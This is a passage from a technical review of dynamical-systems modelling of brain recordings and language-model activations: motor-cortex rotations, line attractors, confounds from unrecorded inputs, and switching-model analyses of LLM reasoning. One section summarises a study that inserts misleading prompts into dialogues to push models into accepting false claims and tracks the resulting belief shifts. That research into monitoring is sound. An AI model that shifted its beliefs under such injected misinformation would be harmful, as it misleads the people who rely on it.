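Models may also fail to transfer between tasks that use the same brain area. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) found that the simple linear dynamics seen in motor cortex during reaching were absent when monkeys grasped objects. In their review of the field, *Universal differential equations as a unifying modeling language for neuroscience* (2025), El-Gazzar and van Gerven warn that flexible models fitted without prior knowledge tend to pick up spurious correlations and depend heavily on minor design choices. They link these problems to failures to replicate results across datasets, tasks and subjects.

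### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in motor cortex rotates during a reach. They treated the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as one vector X, and fitted the rule

dX/dt = MX, where Mᵀ = −M

A matrix with this property is called skew-symmetric. It makes XᵀMX equal to zero, so the direction of change is always at right angles to X. The state can move around the origin, but its distance from the origin stays constant. With two variables, M has rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), and the state travels around a circle at angular speed ω.

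Churchland and colleagues took the rotations as a sign of how the brain produces movement. While the monkey prepares to reach, motor cortex settles into a starting state. Once the movement begins, the activity evolves from that state by a fixed rule, and the muscles receive a combination of the resulting waves. On this view, the neurons do not each represent a quantity such as the direction of the hand.

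A skew-symmetric matrix can only rotate the state, so fitting one to any data will produce a rotation. The evidence for rotational dynamics is that the fit is good and that different reaches rotate in the same direction. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) lists later studies by other groups that found rotations in the motor, visual, prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys, in human motor cortex, and in several areas in rodents. The tasks include reaching, cycling, making decisions and watching repetitive images. These findings could mean that rotation is a common principle of the brain, or that the analysis finds rotations very easily.

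Lebedev and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019). They found that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a sequence that stays the same across conditions. They produced rotations with simulated neurons that had this sequence and no other realistic properties.

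Two neurons are enough to see why. Suppose their firing rates, relative to average, are as follows at four successive moments:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second neuron's firing rate follows the first's with a delay of one step. Plotted against each other, the two rates go around a circle, and a rule that turns the state by 90 degrees at each step fits perfectly. The neurons might drive each other in this way, or they might be unconnected and respond to the same outside signal with different delays.

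A sequence and a rotation are therefore two descriptions of the same data, and the disagreement is over what causes the sequence. The 2024 paper on travelling waves attributes it to waves of activity that spread across the cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) suggests that sensory feedback causes it. In that study, artificial networks trained to control a simulated arm had rotating activity even after the connections that would allow them to generate rotations internally were removed, because feedback from the moving arm was enough to produce them. Monkeys that had to hold an arm steady against a sudden push showed rotations in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

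A coding agent could easily show the same thing. If it repeatedly edits a file, runs the tests and reads the errors, its activations may cycle because its inputs do.

### How a surrogate-data test works

Elsayed and Cunningham published a test in 2017 that addresses part of this dispute. Neural recordings have simple properties that could produce impressive patterns by chance. Firing rates change smoothly, some neurons' rates rise and fall together, and similar movements involve similar activity. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which applies the test to recordings from people with paralysis, explains that the test checks whether a pattern is stronger than these properties alone would produce. The test compares the recording with *surrogate data*, artificial recordings that share the simple properties but are otherwise random.

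*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the recipe in full. The data form a three-dimensional table Z, with an entry for each time t, neuron k and condition c (such as a type of reach). The test then goes as follows:

1. Subtract the average for each time, each neuron and each condition.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of times is, across all neurons and conditions: Σ(i, j) = Σₖ Σ꜀ Z(i, k, c) Z(j, k, c). Do the same for each pair of neurons and each pair of conditions.
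3. Generate many random tables that have the same averages and similarities, on average, but are as random as possible in every other way.
4. Run the original analysis on each random table. For the rotations, this means fitting the rule and recording how well it fits.
5. Count how many random tables score at least as high as the real data. If 30 out of 1,000 do, the p-value is about 0.03.

A researcher can also preserve only some of the similarities in step 3. If surrogates that preserve only the similarities between times match the real score, smoothness alone explains the result.

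Elsayed and Cunningham found that the rotations in motor cortex were stronger than those in the surrogate data, so smoothness and simple correlations do not account for them. But the result may depend on having enough neurons. In the 2021 study of feedback, the rotations were no longer significant when the researchers repeated the test with fewer neurons.

The test also does little to address Lebedev and colleagues' objection. The surrogates preserve similarities between times and between neurons, but not which neuron fires at which time, so they scramble any consistent firing order. Real data with such an order should therefore pass the test, whether the neurons generate the order themselves or receive it from elsewhere.

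*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (2016) offers better evidence for internal dynamics. It starts from what two simple explanations would imply for the same three-dimensional table. If neurons respond to a few outside signals, each neuron's activity is a mixture of those signals, so extra neurons add little new to the table. If the activity instead follows a fixed linear rule, then x(t) = Aᵗx(0), and conditions differ only in their starting states. Every condition is then a mixture of a few basic patterns, so extra conditions add little new.

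Every dataset from visual cortex matched the first description, and every dataset from motor cortex matched the second. Only the existing motor cortex models with internal dynamics reproduced the structure of the motor cortex data. These results favour Churchland and colleagues' account of reaching, but that account is still inferred from recordings of undisturbed activity.

### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

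The best example of a fitted model that was later tested directly comes from research on aggression. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) recorded neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus while male mice met an intruder. Earlier experiments had shown that stimulating these neurons makes a mouse attack, yet few of them are active specifically during attacks.

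The researchers fitted a switching linear model to the recordings from each of six mice. The models had seven or eight variables and three or four regimes, and the current state could influence the switches between regimes. In the regime in which most attacks happened, one variable changed far more slowly than the others, with a time constant of over 100 seconds. (With one-second time steps, a time constant of 100 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.99.) The variable was low while the mouse sniffed the intruder, higher when it mounted the intruder to show dominance, and highest when it attacked. The researchers gave the models no information about these behaviours.

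A variable that decays this slowly adds up its inputs, which makes its axis an approximate line attractor. Nair and colleagues scored this as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest time constant and the second longest. They took a score above zero as a sign of a line attractor, and all six mice scored above zero. But any difference between the two time constants gives a score above zero, so passing this threshold is weak evidence. It is more convincing that the same method gave scores close to zero in a neighbouring region involved in mating. Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants also spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77).

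The slow variable could still have had other causes. Another brain region might have been sending a slowly rising signal, for example, and Qian and colleagues' simulations show that recording only some of the neurons can also create an apparent line attractor. Nair and colleagues had some informal evidence against such alternatives. When they replaced the first intruder with a second, the activity jumped away from the line and then returned to almost the same point on it. But they acknowledged that a definitive test would require changing the neural activity directly.

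Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Controlling individual neurons with light requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. It can still watch other mice fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contribute to the slow variable are the same whether the mouse is fighting or watching. The researchers recorded each mouse as it watched a fight, fitted the switching model, and removed the other mice. They then picked the five neurons that contributed most to the slow variable and stimulated them for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

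The model predicts that with a time constant of 100 seconds, e^(−20/100), or 82%, of a pulse's effect should remain when the next pulse arrives 20 seconds later, so the effects should add up. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% would remain.

In eight mice, activity along the line rose with successive pulses and did not return to its original level between them. In seven mice, the researchers also stimulated five neurons that contributed to a faster variable. This pushed the activity away from the line, but the activity returned during each pause, and the effects of the pulses did not accumulate.

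Two further experiments make the result hard to explain in other ways. In the first, the researchers used stimulation to move the activity along the line and then to push it off. The activity came back to its new position instead of its original one, which distinguishes a line of resting states from a single resting state that the activity approaches slowly. In the second, they stimulated randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither variable, and the activity did not move along either axis.

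Neurons that the light did not target also accumulated the pulses, which suggests that the network holds the total through its connections. The time constant had been fitted earlier to passive recordings, made while the mice watched a fight. It was longer in mice where stimulating one neuron had a stronger effect on the others, so the passive estimate correlated with a measurement made by intervention (r² = 0.87 in eight mice).

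Vinograd and colleagues also found that the activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse, whereas a linear rule with a time constant of 100 seconds predicts that a fourth pulse would raise the peak by another 22%. The line therefore covers a limited range, and the fitted rule is unreliable beyond it. How fast activity rose while the mouse watched a fight was unrelated to the strength of the connections, so the rise may come from outside the region even though the slow decay does not. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment confirms how the activity moves but does not show that moving it along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

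A second group of experiments, on female mice, tested the forecasts more directly. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024), researchers briefly inhibited neurons in the same region while the animals moved freely. The activity left the line and then returned to the nearest resting point. The researchers had fitted their model without data from the inhibition or the 20 seconds after it, but it still predicted the path of the recovery.

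### Perturbing motor cortex

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, applied the same approach to motor cortex. They stimulated it with light or electrical current while monkeys were reaching, and fitted a model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons to the effects. The activity during a reach behaved like a self-contained system with few dimensions. Stimulation disturbed the monkey's movement only to the extent that it changed the activity within those dimensions, and large changes outside them had little effect.

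This result supports the broader part of Churchland and colleagues' claim, that a small set of variables with its own dynamics shapes activity during a reach. It also gives a reason to focus on those variables, since changing them changes what the animal does. It does not establish whether rotation is the best description of the dynamics, or how much of the rotation depends on feedback from the arm. An equivalent experiment on an agent would change its activations by the same amount inside and outside the fitted dimensions and compare the effects on its next actions.

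The line attractor in the hypothalamus has thus passed tests by direct perturbation, within a limited range, as has the claim that motor cortex activity during reaching follows its own dynamics. The evidence for LFADS includes trials in which experimenters suddenly shifted the cursor that a monkey was steering. LFADS inferred inputs at about the right times, but the shift changed the task, not the neural state, so these trials did not test the fitted rule.

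The studies that proposed the loops in the worm and the linear and nonlinear models of the resting brain did not test them with perturbations. For the resting brain, a perturbation could help decide between the linear and nonlinear models. In a stable linear system, activity returns to the same resting state after a perturbation of any size. If there are several attractors, a large enough perturbation should sometimes leave activity in a different one.

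## Confounds: how a fit can show dynamics that are not there

Vinograd and colleagues had to stimulate the mouse hypothalamus because a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain could have produced the same recordings. The same doubt applies to any model fitted to undisturbed activity. A small calculation shows how large the resulting error can be.

### An input that persists

Suppose x is one number computed from an agent's activations, and u is an outside influence that the researcher does not record:

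x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) + noise

Any disturbance to x halves at each step, so x forgets it in one or two steps. A researcher who has only x will regress each value on the previous one. With unlimited data, the slope is

0.5 + cov(u, x) / var(x)

The second term would vanish if u and x were unrelated, but u is usually high when x is high, like the unrecorded neuron in Qian and colleagues' example. The covariance is 1.64 times the variance of u, and the variance of x is 3.52 times the variance of u, so the slope is 0.5 + 1.64/3.52, or about 0.97. Under the fitted rule, a disturbance takes nearly 30 steps to shrink to 37% of its size, instead of the true 1.4. The fitted slope is even higher than the input's own 0.9, yet the fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.93.

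The error again appears at a longer lag. The fitted rule predicts a correlation of 0.70 between values of x ten steps apart, but the real correlation is 0.41. Adding the delayed value x(t−1) to the rule corrects the forecasts, because x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 0.45x(t−1) + noise describes x exactly. This equation has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. However, a system with a memory of 0.9 and an input with a persistence of 0.5 would lead to the same equation, so recordings of x alone cannot determine which eigenvalue belongs to the system.

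Several things could act as u in an agent, including the task text, which stays the same throughout an episode and remains available to attention. Suppose the true slope from one step's x to the next is 0.5, and each task adds its own constant to x at every step, along with random noise. In each episode, x then hovers around a single resting point that depends on the task. If the constants vary as much as the noise does, a regression that pools all the episodes gives a slope of 0.875, and the slope approaches 1 as the tasks become more different. With a slope of 1, x stays wherever it is, so the pooled data would suggest a line attractor that no episode has. Differences in task difficulty can have the same effect. Fitting a separate constant for each episode removes this error but makes the estimated slope too low if the episodes are short. With ten transitions per episode, it would be about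 0.34.

The growing context is another such input. If its influence on x rises steadily, x rises too, and a regression again gives a slope near 1.

Repeated tool output can create a rhythm in an agent's activity that does not come from its internal dynamics. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024), in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior*, give the example of a subject who follows a moving target by hand. If the target goes up and down once a second, motor cortex activity will have a one-second rhythm, and if the target slows to a two-second cycle, so will the activity. They also simulated a brain with fixed internal dynamics that performed three cursor tasks. Methods that did not account for the target inferred different internal dynamics for different tasks. When the targets went around a circle in order, these methods found a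 rhythm close to 0.2 cycles per second, the main frequency of the target's movement.

### Smooth paths from random steps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to reduce activations to the few directions, or components, with the most variance. Purely random steps produce paths that look smooth in two or three components, so a smooth path alone does not show that the activations follow a simple rule.

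Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a state that moves by an independent random step each time. If the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. This happens because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. The similarity between the states at two times therefore depends only on how many steps they share, which is the same for every such walk, so PCA always finds the same patterns over time. In a walk of n steps, the position along component k follows the curve cos(πkt/n). The first component moves smoothly from one end to the other, the second goes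 out and comes back, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the match with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. An agent episode with 60 turns and 4,000 activations per turn could easily have enough dimensions relative to its length for the same patterns to appear.

The methods described earlier would fit these curves very well. Each cosine obeys

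z(t+1) = 2cos(πk/n) z(t) − z(t−1)

so dynamic mode decomposition with one delay would report a lasting oscillation with almost no error. Yet no rule could have predicted the steps. The forecasts succeed only because the researcher computed the components from the whole walk, including the part that the model then "predicts".

Neuroscientists know the problem from Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations". A commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), points out that PCA optimises particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation. Timing differences between trials can also produce wave-shaped components. If the same bump in activity comes slightly earlier in some trials than in others, the trials differ mainly along the bump's two slopes, in opposite directions. The principal component that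 captures this difference looks like one cycle of an oscillation, even though the activity in each trial is a single bump.

A pull towards a resting point can also be misread. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied the walk x(t) = (1 − α)x(t−1) + noise, which in one dimension keeps returning to zero. In thousands of dimensions, some coordinates are always far from zero, so the state stays at a nearly constant distance from the centre. That distance is 1/√(α(2 − α)) typical noise steps, or 2.3 steps for α = 0.1. Someone who plotted it might conclude that the attractor is a shell, when it is the point at the centre.

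A researcher can test for these artefacts by making random walks from the recording. To make each walk, the researcher takes the changes from each turn to the next, reverses the sign of about half of them at random, and adds them up again. If PCA on these walks gives similar curves and shares of variance, the original curves are not evidence of a rule.

Another useful check is to compute the components on some episodes and apply them to others. If the steps are equally likely in all 4,000 directions, the top two components of one random walk should capture only about 0.05% of the variance in another. The curve has the same shape in every walk, so finding a parabola in every episode doesn't count as replication. But components can also transfer because of drift. When a walk drifts steadily, its first component lies along the direction of the drift. If activations drift the same way in every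 episode as the context grows, this component will transfer perfectly to new episodes and may measure only context length.

### Correlations between slow series

In 2021, Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. As The Transmitter explains, his report was a satirical demonstration of *nonsense correlations*, which arise between unrelated variables that both change slowly.

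Standard significance tests assume that samples are independent. Two unrelated series of 60 turns, each with a persistence of 0.9, hold only about as much information as six independent pairs of values, because each value largely repeats the last. With 60 samples, a correlation above about 0.25 is significant at the 5% level under the usual test, but roughly half of such unrelated pairs of series would exceed this. In an agent episode, the context length, the number of files edited and the share of tests that pass all tend to change slowly, so any slowly drifting direction in the activations may correlate with them.

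*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compares several remedies on simulated signals that drift slowly. One of the best is the pseudosession method, which requires the experimenter to have generated one of the two signals at random. The experimenter generates many more signals by the same procedure and checks whether the original correlates with the recording more strongly than the new ones do. This would work for hints that a harness adds at random turns, but not for test results, because the experimenter can't draw new test results from a known distribution.

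Session permutation, which also did well, compares a recording from one session with the variables from other sessions. An agent researcher could compare the activations from one episode with the test results from other episodes, and would need at least 19 others to reach the 5% significance level. Peer Community in Neuroscience's *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?* reports that on Meijer's data, this method and another that shifts one series in time both cut the number of correlated neurons to acceptable levels. Meijer traced the original correlations to how slowly the prices changed.

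For a single long recording, a common option is to cut one series into blocks, shuffle the blocks and recompute the correlation many times. Shuffling preserves the slow variation within each block but breaks the alignment with the other series. The blocks must be longer than the time over which the series is autocorrelated, which is difficult in a short episode. Sixty turns in blocks of 20 give three blocks and six possible orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

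Shuffling within many episodes at once gives more combinations but destroys any trend that lasts a whole episode, so two unrelated quantities that both rise as the context grows will seem significantly related. Schaworonkow, Blythe and colleagues' *Power-Law Dynamics in Neuronal and Behavioral Data Introduce Spurious Correlations* attributes the problem to fluctuations whose correlations fade so gradually that they have no typical duration. For such data, no block length is clearly long enough.

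Surrogates of any kind can show that a pattern is stronger than slow variation would produce, but they cannot show whether it comes from inside or outside the system. The dispute over rotations in motor cortex is an example of this limit.

### Measuring the input and adding it to the model

The direct fix for a missing input is to record it and include it in the model. In the example above, regressing x(t+1) on both x(t) and u(t) gives the correct coefficients, 0.5 and 1. Vahidi and colleagues developed a method that does this for linear models with hidden states, and on their simulated brain it recovered the same internal dynamics from all three tasks. They also applied it to motor and premotor cortex recordings from three monkeys performing two tasks, with the target's position as the input. The internal dynamics related to movement were largely similar across animals and tasks, but methods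 that left out the input did not show this similarity. According to *BRAID*, researchers often leave out even inputs that are easy to measure.

For an agent, the input u could combine several parts of the transcript. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) studies small agents trained by reward and uses the current observation, previous action and previous reward as the input. For a coding agent, these might be the latest tool output, the command before it and the test result.

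But if u contains only new text, the influence of older text in the cache may still appear in the fit as the vector's own memory. The researcher would also have to add a summary of the older text to u, and choosing that summary is much of the original problem.

Missing variables cause another error even when u is complete. The input also affects the unrecorded variables, and some of that effect reaches the recorded ones a few steps later. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) show in *InputDSA* that ordinary regression then fails to separate the input's effect from the internal dynamics. They simulated systems of 20 variables, recorded two, and tested whether the fitted models could be used to group systems that respond to inputs in the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, ordinary regression scored 0.19, while a *subspace* method, which first estimates the hidden state from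 past and future recordings, scored 0.83.

Huang and colleagues also trained 15 small recurrent networks to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind. They compared the five best, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts, with five that never succeeded. The two groups differed clearly in how inputs changed the network's state, but not significantly in their internal dynamics. Researchers who tried to explain an agent's failure from its internal dynamics alone would have missed this difference.

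Separating a system's own dynamics from the effect of its input becomes difficult or impossible when the input is a linear function of the state. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) tests this on simulated systems. With an independent input and a true eigenvalue of 0.60, the estimate from plain dynamic mode decomposition rose to 0.67 as the input became stronger, while a subspace method stayed at 0.60. When the input depended strongly on the state, the subspace estimate also became unreliable and could exceed 1. The input has this kind of dependence when a language model reads its own output, or when an agent's commands determine what its tools return.

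The same paper estimates how much of the change in the activations of five language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, comes from their input. It takes the activations at the last 12 tokens of short statements as the state and eight principal components of the token embeddings as the input. The input explained 48% to 56% of the variance in the next state, and the current state explained another 26% to 33%. The paper therefore classes all five models as driven mainly by input, unlike several areas of animal cortex. When it reanalyzed two of the models with two input components instead of eight, the input's share fell from almost 60% to about 20% and both models changed category, so the classification depends on how the researcher represents the text.

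The percentage split also depends on whether the input or the state is credited first. In the example with x and u, the two together predict the next x perfectly. The input alone explains 94% of its variance, which leaves 6% for the state. But the state alone explains 93%, so crediting it first would leave 7% for the input. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* always credits the input first. When the input and the state are strongly correlated, the split reflects the order of crediting as much as it reflects the system.

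### Using differences between repeats

Repeating the same condition can remove an input that nobody has measured. Suppose every repeat receives exactly the same u(t) and differs only through independent noise. Averaging x across the repeats at each step, and subtracting the average from each repeat, leaves a residual r that follows

r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + noise

The input has cancelled, and regression gives 0.5. This approach is called residual dynamics. Mante presents it in *Residual population dynamics as a window into neural computation* as a way to separate a network's internal dynamics from its inputs.

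The averages that researchers often plot contain much less information about the rule. A system with a memory of 0.9 could follow the same average path if a different input compensated, but deviations from the path would fade more slowly. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated systems whose internal dynamics differ but whose average paths could not be used to tell them apart. A measure that tracks how the noise develops over time could distinguish the systems.

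The method fails if each repeat has its own slowly changing input u, because subtracting the average leaves that variation in place, and the slope is 0.97 again. In brains, it is hard to know which case applies. *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) notes that others had attributed fluctuations shared by many neurons to outside signals, and shows that strong connections within a network can also produce them. Its fitted model of mouse auditory cortex suggests that internally generated noise and noise from outside are of similar size.

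The residuals also need not follow the same rule under every input. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) shows that internally generated variability interacts nonlinearly with stimulus-evoked activity. Residuals measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the residuals under another.

Repeated agent episodes start with identical inputs but soon diverge. If one run opens the tax module and another opens the database schema, they read different text from then on. Replaying one fixed transcript would prevent this, but the activations would be practically identical and leave no residuals. A possible compromise is to let the model sample its own words while a mock tool returns the same scripted output at each turn. Even then, the model's earlier words differ between runs and remain in the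 context, so they can act as a persistent input to the newest vector.

### Changing the state or the input directly

A perturbation separates memory from input, even when the researcher doesn't have a full list of the inputs. In the example, if a researcher adds 1 to x and compares it with an undisturbed copy that receives the same u, the difference shrinks to 0.125 after three steps. The rule with a slope of 0.97 predicts a difference of 0.90.

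Some of the best evidence that cortical activity depends on outside signals during movement comes from an experiment that cut off an input. Researchers recorded motor cortex in mice that were reaching and grasping, and silenced the thalamus, a deep brain structure that sends signals to the cortex. This disrupted both cortical activity and limb movement at every stage of the reach, so the input does more than set a starting state. Stimulating the thalamic fibres also disturbed the activity and movement, by amounts that depended on the stimulation frequency.

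In another part of the experiment, the researchers forced the cortex into an abnormal state and then released it. Sometimes it produced the reaching pattern without first passing through its usual starting state, and sometimes it didn't produce the pattern. The researchers thought outside inputs probably explained the difference. But the current state of the cortex and activity in the thalamus also helped predict how cortical activity would change, so the pattern seems to come from several regions acting together. O'Shea and colleagues' results in monkeys looked more like those of a self-contained system, and the balance between internal dynamics and outside inputs may differ between species and tasks.

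The balance between inputs and internal dynamics can also shift within a single decision. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* fits a flexible model to rats' frontal cortex and finds that inputs dominate at first and internal dynamics later. Huang and colleagues found a similar shift in the same task with their linear method. In *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) attribute the changes of state in motor cortex during a reach to outside input. They base this on artificial networks built to reproduce the recorded firing rates, which is weaker evidence than silencing the input. Reproducing the recordings isn't enough to identify the mechanism. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, models in which context changed the inputs,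 the internal dynamics or both all explained the data. The paper proposes perturbing the activity or the inputs to decide between them.

Perturbing an agent is easier than perturbing a brain, because a researcher can copy the cache and files and run perturbed and unperturbed versions side by side. The main difficulty is that the perturbation can return through the tools. A changed activation may lead to a different command, which changes a file that the agent reads ten turns later. The two versions would then still differ even if the perturbation's direct effect on the activations had died out within a turn. Holding the tool outputs fixed prevents this but measures only the model's own memory, while letting the tools respond measures the combined memory of the agent and its environment. A very large perturbation may also push the activations into states that never occur in normal use, and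 the recovery from there need not resemble the dynamics of an ordinary episode.

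## Language model activations within a single response

A single response is simpler to model than an agent episode because, after the prompt, the language model usually processes only the text it writes itself. The two largest studies of such responses both use one activation vector per written sentence and fit switching linear models.

### Four regimes from eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 chains of written reasoning from eight open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models were answering benchmark questions on arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. The chains contained about 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next, only about four per chain. The researchers kept 40 directions, which account for about half of the variance.

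They began with a single linear rule for all the transitions, which predicted the next sentence's vector with an R² of 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, which Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign of separate regimes. Standard criteria that trade off fit against the number of parameters favoured four. The full model is

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(MₖVᵀh(t) + bₖ) + noise

where h is the activation vector, V contains the 40 directions, and each regime k has its own matrix Mₖ and offset bₖ. The model predicts changes only within those 40 directions and carries the rest of the vector forward unchanged.

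On held-out chains, switching raised R² to 0.68. A separate comparison of simplified versions puts the full model at 0.74:

| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| Single linear rule, all directions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant to the last state | 0.35 |

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, or being stuck in a failure loop. They don't report testing these labels against the text.

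The gain from switching may come partly from how they inferred the regimes. To predict the next vector, the model needs the current probability of each regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define this probability using only past and present vectors, but they computed it with the forward–backward procedure, which normally uses the whole recording, including the vector to be predicted. Such a leak can produce a large gain even if there are no regimes. If the errors of a linear rule in one dimension are pure bell-shaped noise, knowing only whether each error is positive or negative is enough to remove 64% of their variance. The rise from 0.51 to 0.68 corresponds to removing 35%. Four regimes in 40 dimensions would reveal less about each error than the sign does in one dimension, so a leak need not explain the whole gain. A score based strictly on past vectors would show how much of the gain, if any,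 is due to a leak.

### How copying the last state would score

Carson and Reisizadeh do not report a score for the "no change" forecast. The nearest equivalent, in the last row of the table, copies the last state and adds a constant that depends on the regime. It scores 0.35, and plain copying would probably score no higher on the same data.

A rough calculation gives a somewhat higher figure. Suppose a quantity has a stable mean and variance, and a linear rule predicts its next value from its last with an R² of 0.51. The correlation between successive values is then √0.51, or about 0.71, and copying the last value gives an R² of 2 × 0.71 − 1, or about 0.43. On either estimate, much of the linear rule's score comes from the similarity between successive vectors. The switching model would still score well above copying, if its score does not depend on a leak.

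The choice of data also puts copying at a disadvantage. Carson and Reisizadeh removed transitions in which the vector moved less than a set distance, to reduce "jitter" from minor variations. Copying predicts these transitions best, so restoring them could narrow the gap between copying and the fitted models.

### Transfer between tasks and models

A rule fitted to one model's activations worked fairly well on other tasks but poorly on other families of models. For example, a rule fitted to Llama-2-70B's reasoning on arithmetic problems had an R² of 0.73 on that data, 0.65 on questions that require a strategy and 0.62 on common-sense questions. It scored 0.48 on arithmetic and 0.37 on strategy questions when applied to Mistral-7B. The score was 0.55 between two sizes of Gemma, a family of Google models. The lowest transfer score was 0.28, for Phi-3-Medium on questions about everyday physics,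 below the 0.35 of the version that adds only a constant.

The low scores between families may not be due only to different dynamics. Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and their axes are unrelated, so the same dynamics could look different in each model's coordinates. Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they matched the two sets of coordinates. A fair test would first search for the affine change of coordinates that best aligns the models.

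### Misinformation inserted into the reasoning

In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh tried to predict when a model would come to accept a false claim. They gave Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B questions on twelve themes, including vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some dialogues were neutral, while in others the researchers inserted misleading prompts at planned points. This produced about 3,000 trajectories of about 50 sentences each. After each sentence they also asked the model whether the false claim was true, and calculated a belief score:

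P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

In most dialogues, the belief score either stayed near 0 or jumped towards 1. The switching model therefore has three regimes, labelled factual, uncertain and misinformed. It predicted the next state with an R² of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, and correctly predicted whether the final belief score would exceed 0.5 in 88% of Llama dialogues and 85% of Gemma dialogues.

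The paper gives conflicting scores for the methods it compares with the switching model. In the text, a single linear rule has an R² of about 0.45 and a recurrent network about 0.57 to 0.58. In the results table, the linear rule scores 0.35 and 0.33 on the two models, and the recurrent network scores 0.48 and 0.46. The accuracies for the final belief also differ, ranging from 62% to 78% in the text and from 52% to 68% in the table. The switching model scores higher in both, but its lead over the recurrent network in R² is roughly twice as large in the table.

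The switching model's lead over the recurrent network is better evidence for regimes than its lead over the linear rule. As the logistic map example showed, a switching model can beat a linear rule just by approximating a curve with straight pieces. A recurrent network is a single nonlinear rule that can represent the curve directly. But it could also have scored lower because it needs more data.

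The misleading prompts are an outside input that appears to cause the sudden changes. To simulate a poisoned dialogue, Carson and Reisizadeh had to push the fitted state by an amount estimated from real poisoned dialogues. Without those pushes, the simulation did not reproduce the rapid shifts in belief. The rule may describe how a model settles after such a prompt, but it does not predict when one will arrive.

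A useful baseline for predicting the final belief would be a predictor that uses only whether the dialogue contains misleading prompts. If most poisoned dialogues end in acceptance and most neutral ones do not, this baseline would do well without any activations. Carson and Reisizadeh do not report such a baseline. They also do not report how many of the 50 sentences their model receives before it makes its prediction, which matters because an alarm would need the prediction early.

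### Base models and their reasoning-tuned versions

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues used switching models to compare four base models with versions trained further to reason at length. Three pairs consist of a Llama or Qwen model and a version trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The fourth pair is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. All eight models worked through problems from three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

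Instead of PCA, Harrasse and colleagues compressed the activations with CEBRA, a method first developed for brain recordings. CEBRA trains a neural network to place certain pairs of vectors close together and others far apart. Here the close pairs were neighbouring sentences from one solution, and the distant pairs were sentences far apart in a solution or from different problems. For a sentence a, its neighbour b and a set of distant sentences c, training minimises

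−log [ exp(a·b/τ) / (exp(a·b/τ) + Σ exp(a·c/τ)) ]

where a·b measures the similarity of the two compressed vectors and τ sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses. The loss is small when a is much more similar to its neighbour than to anything else.

They then fitted the switching model by expectation-maximisation and chose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. They summarised each fit with several measures. *Persistence* is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. The *effective number of regimes* counts regimes according to how evenly the model uses them. *Transition structure* measures how far the transition probabilities are from those of a system whose next regime is random. The averages across the four benchmarks are below, with the base model first.

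| Model pair | Effective regimes | Persistence | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
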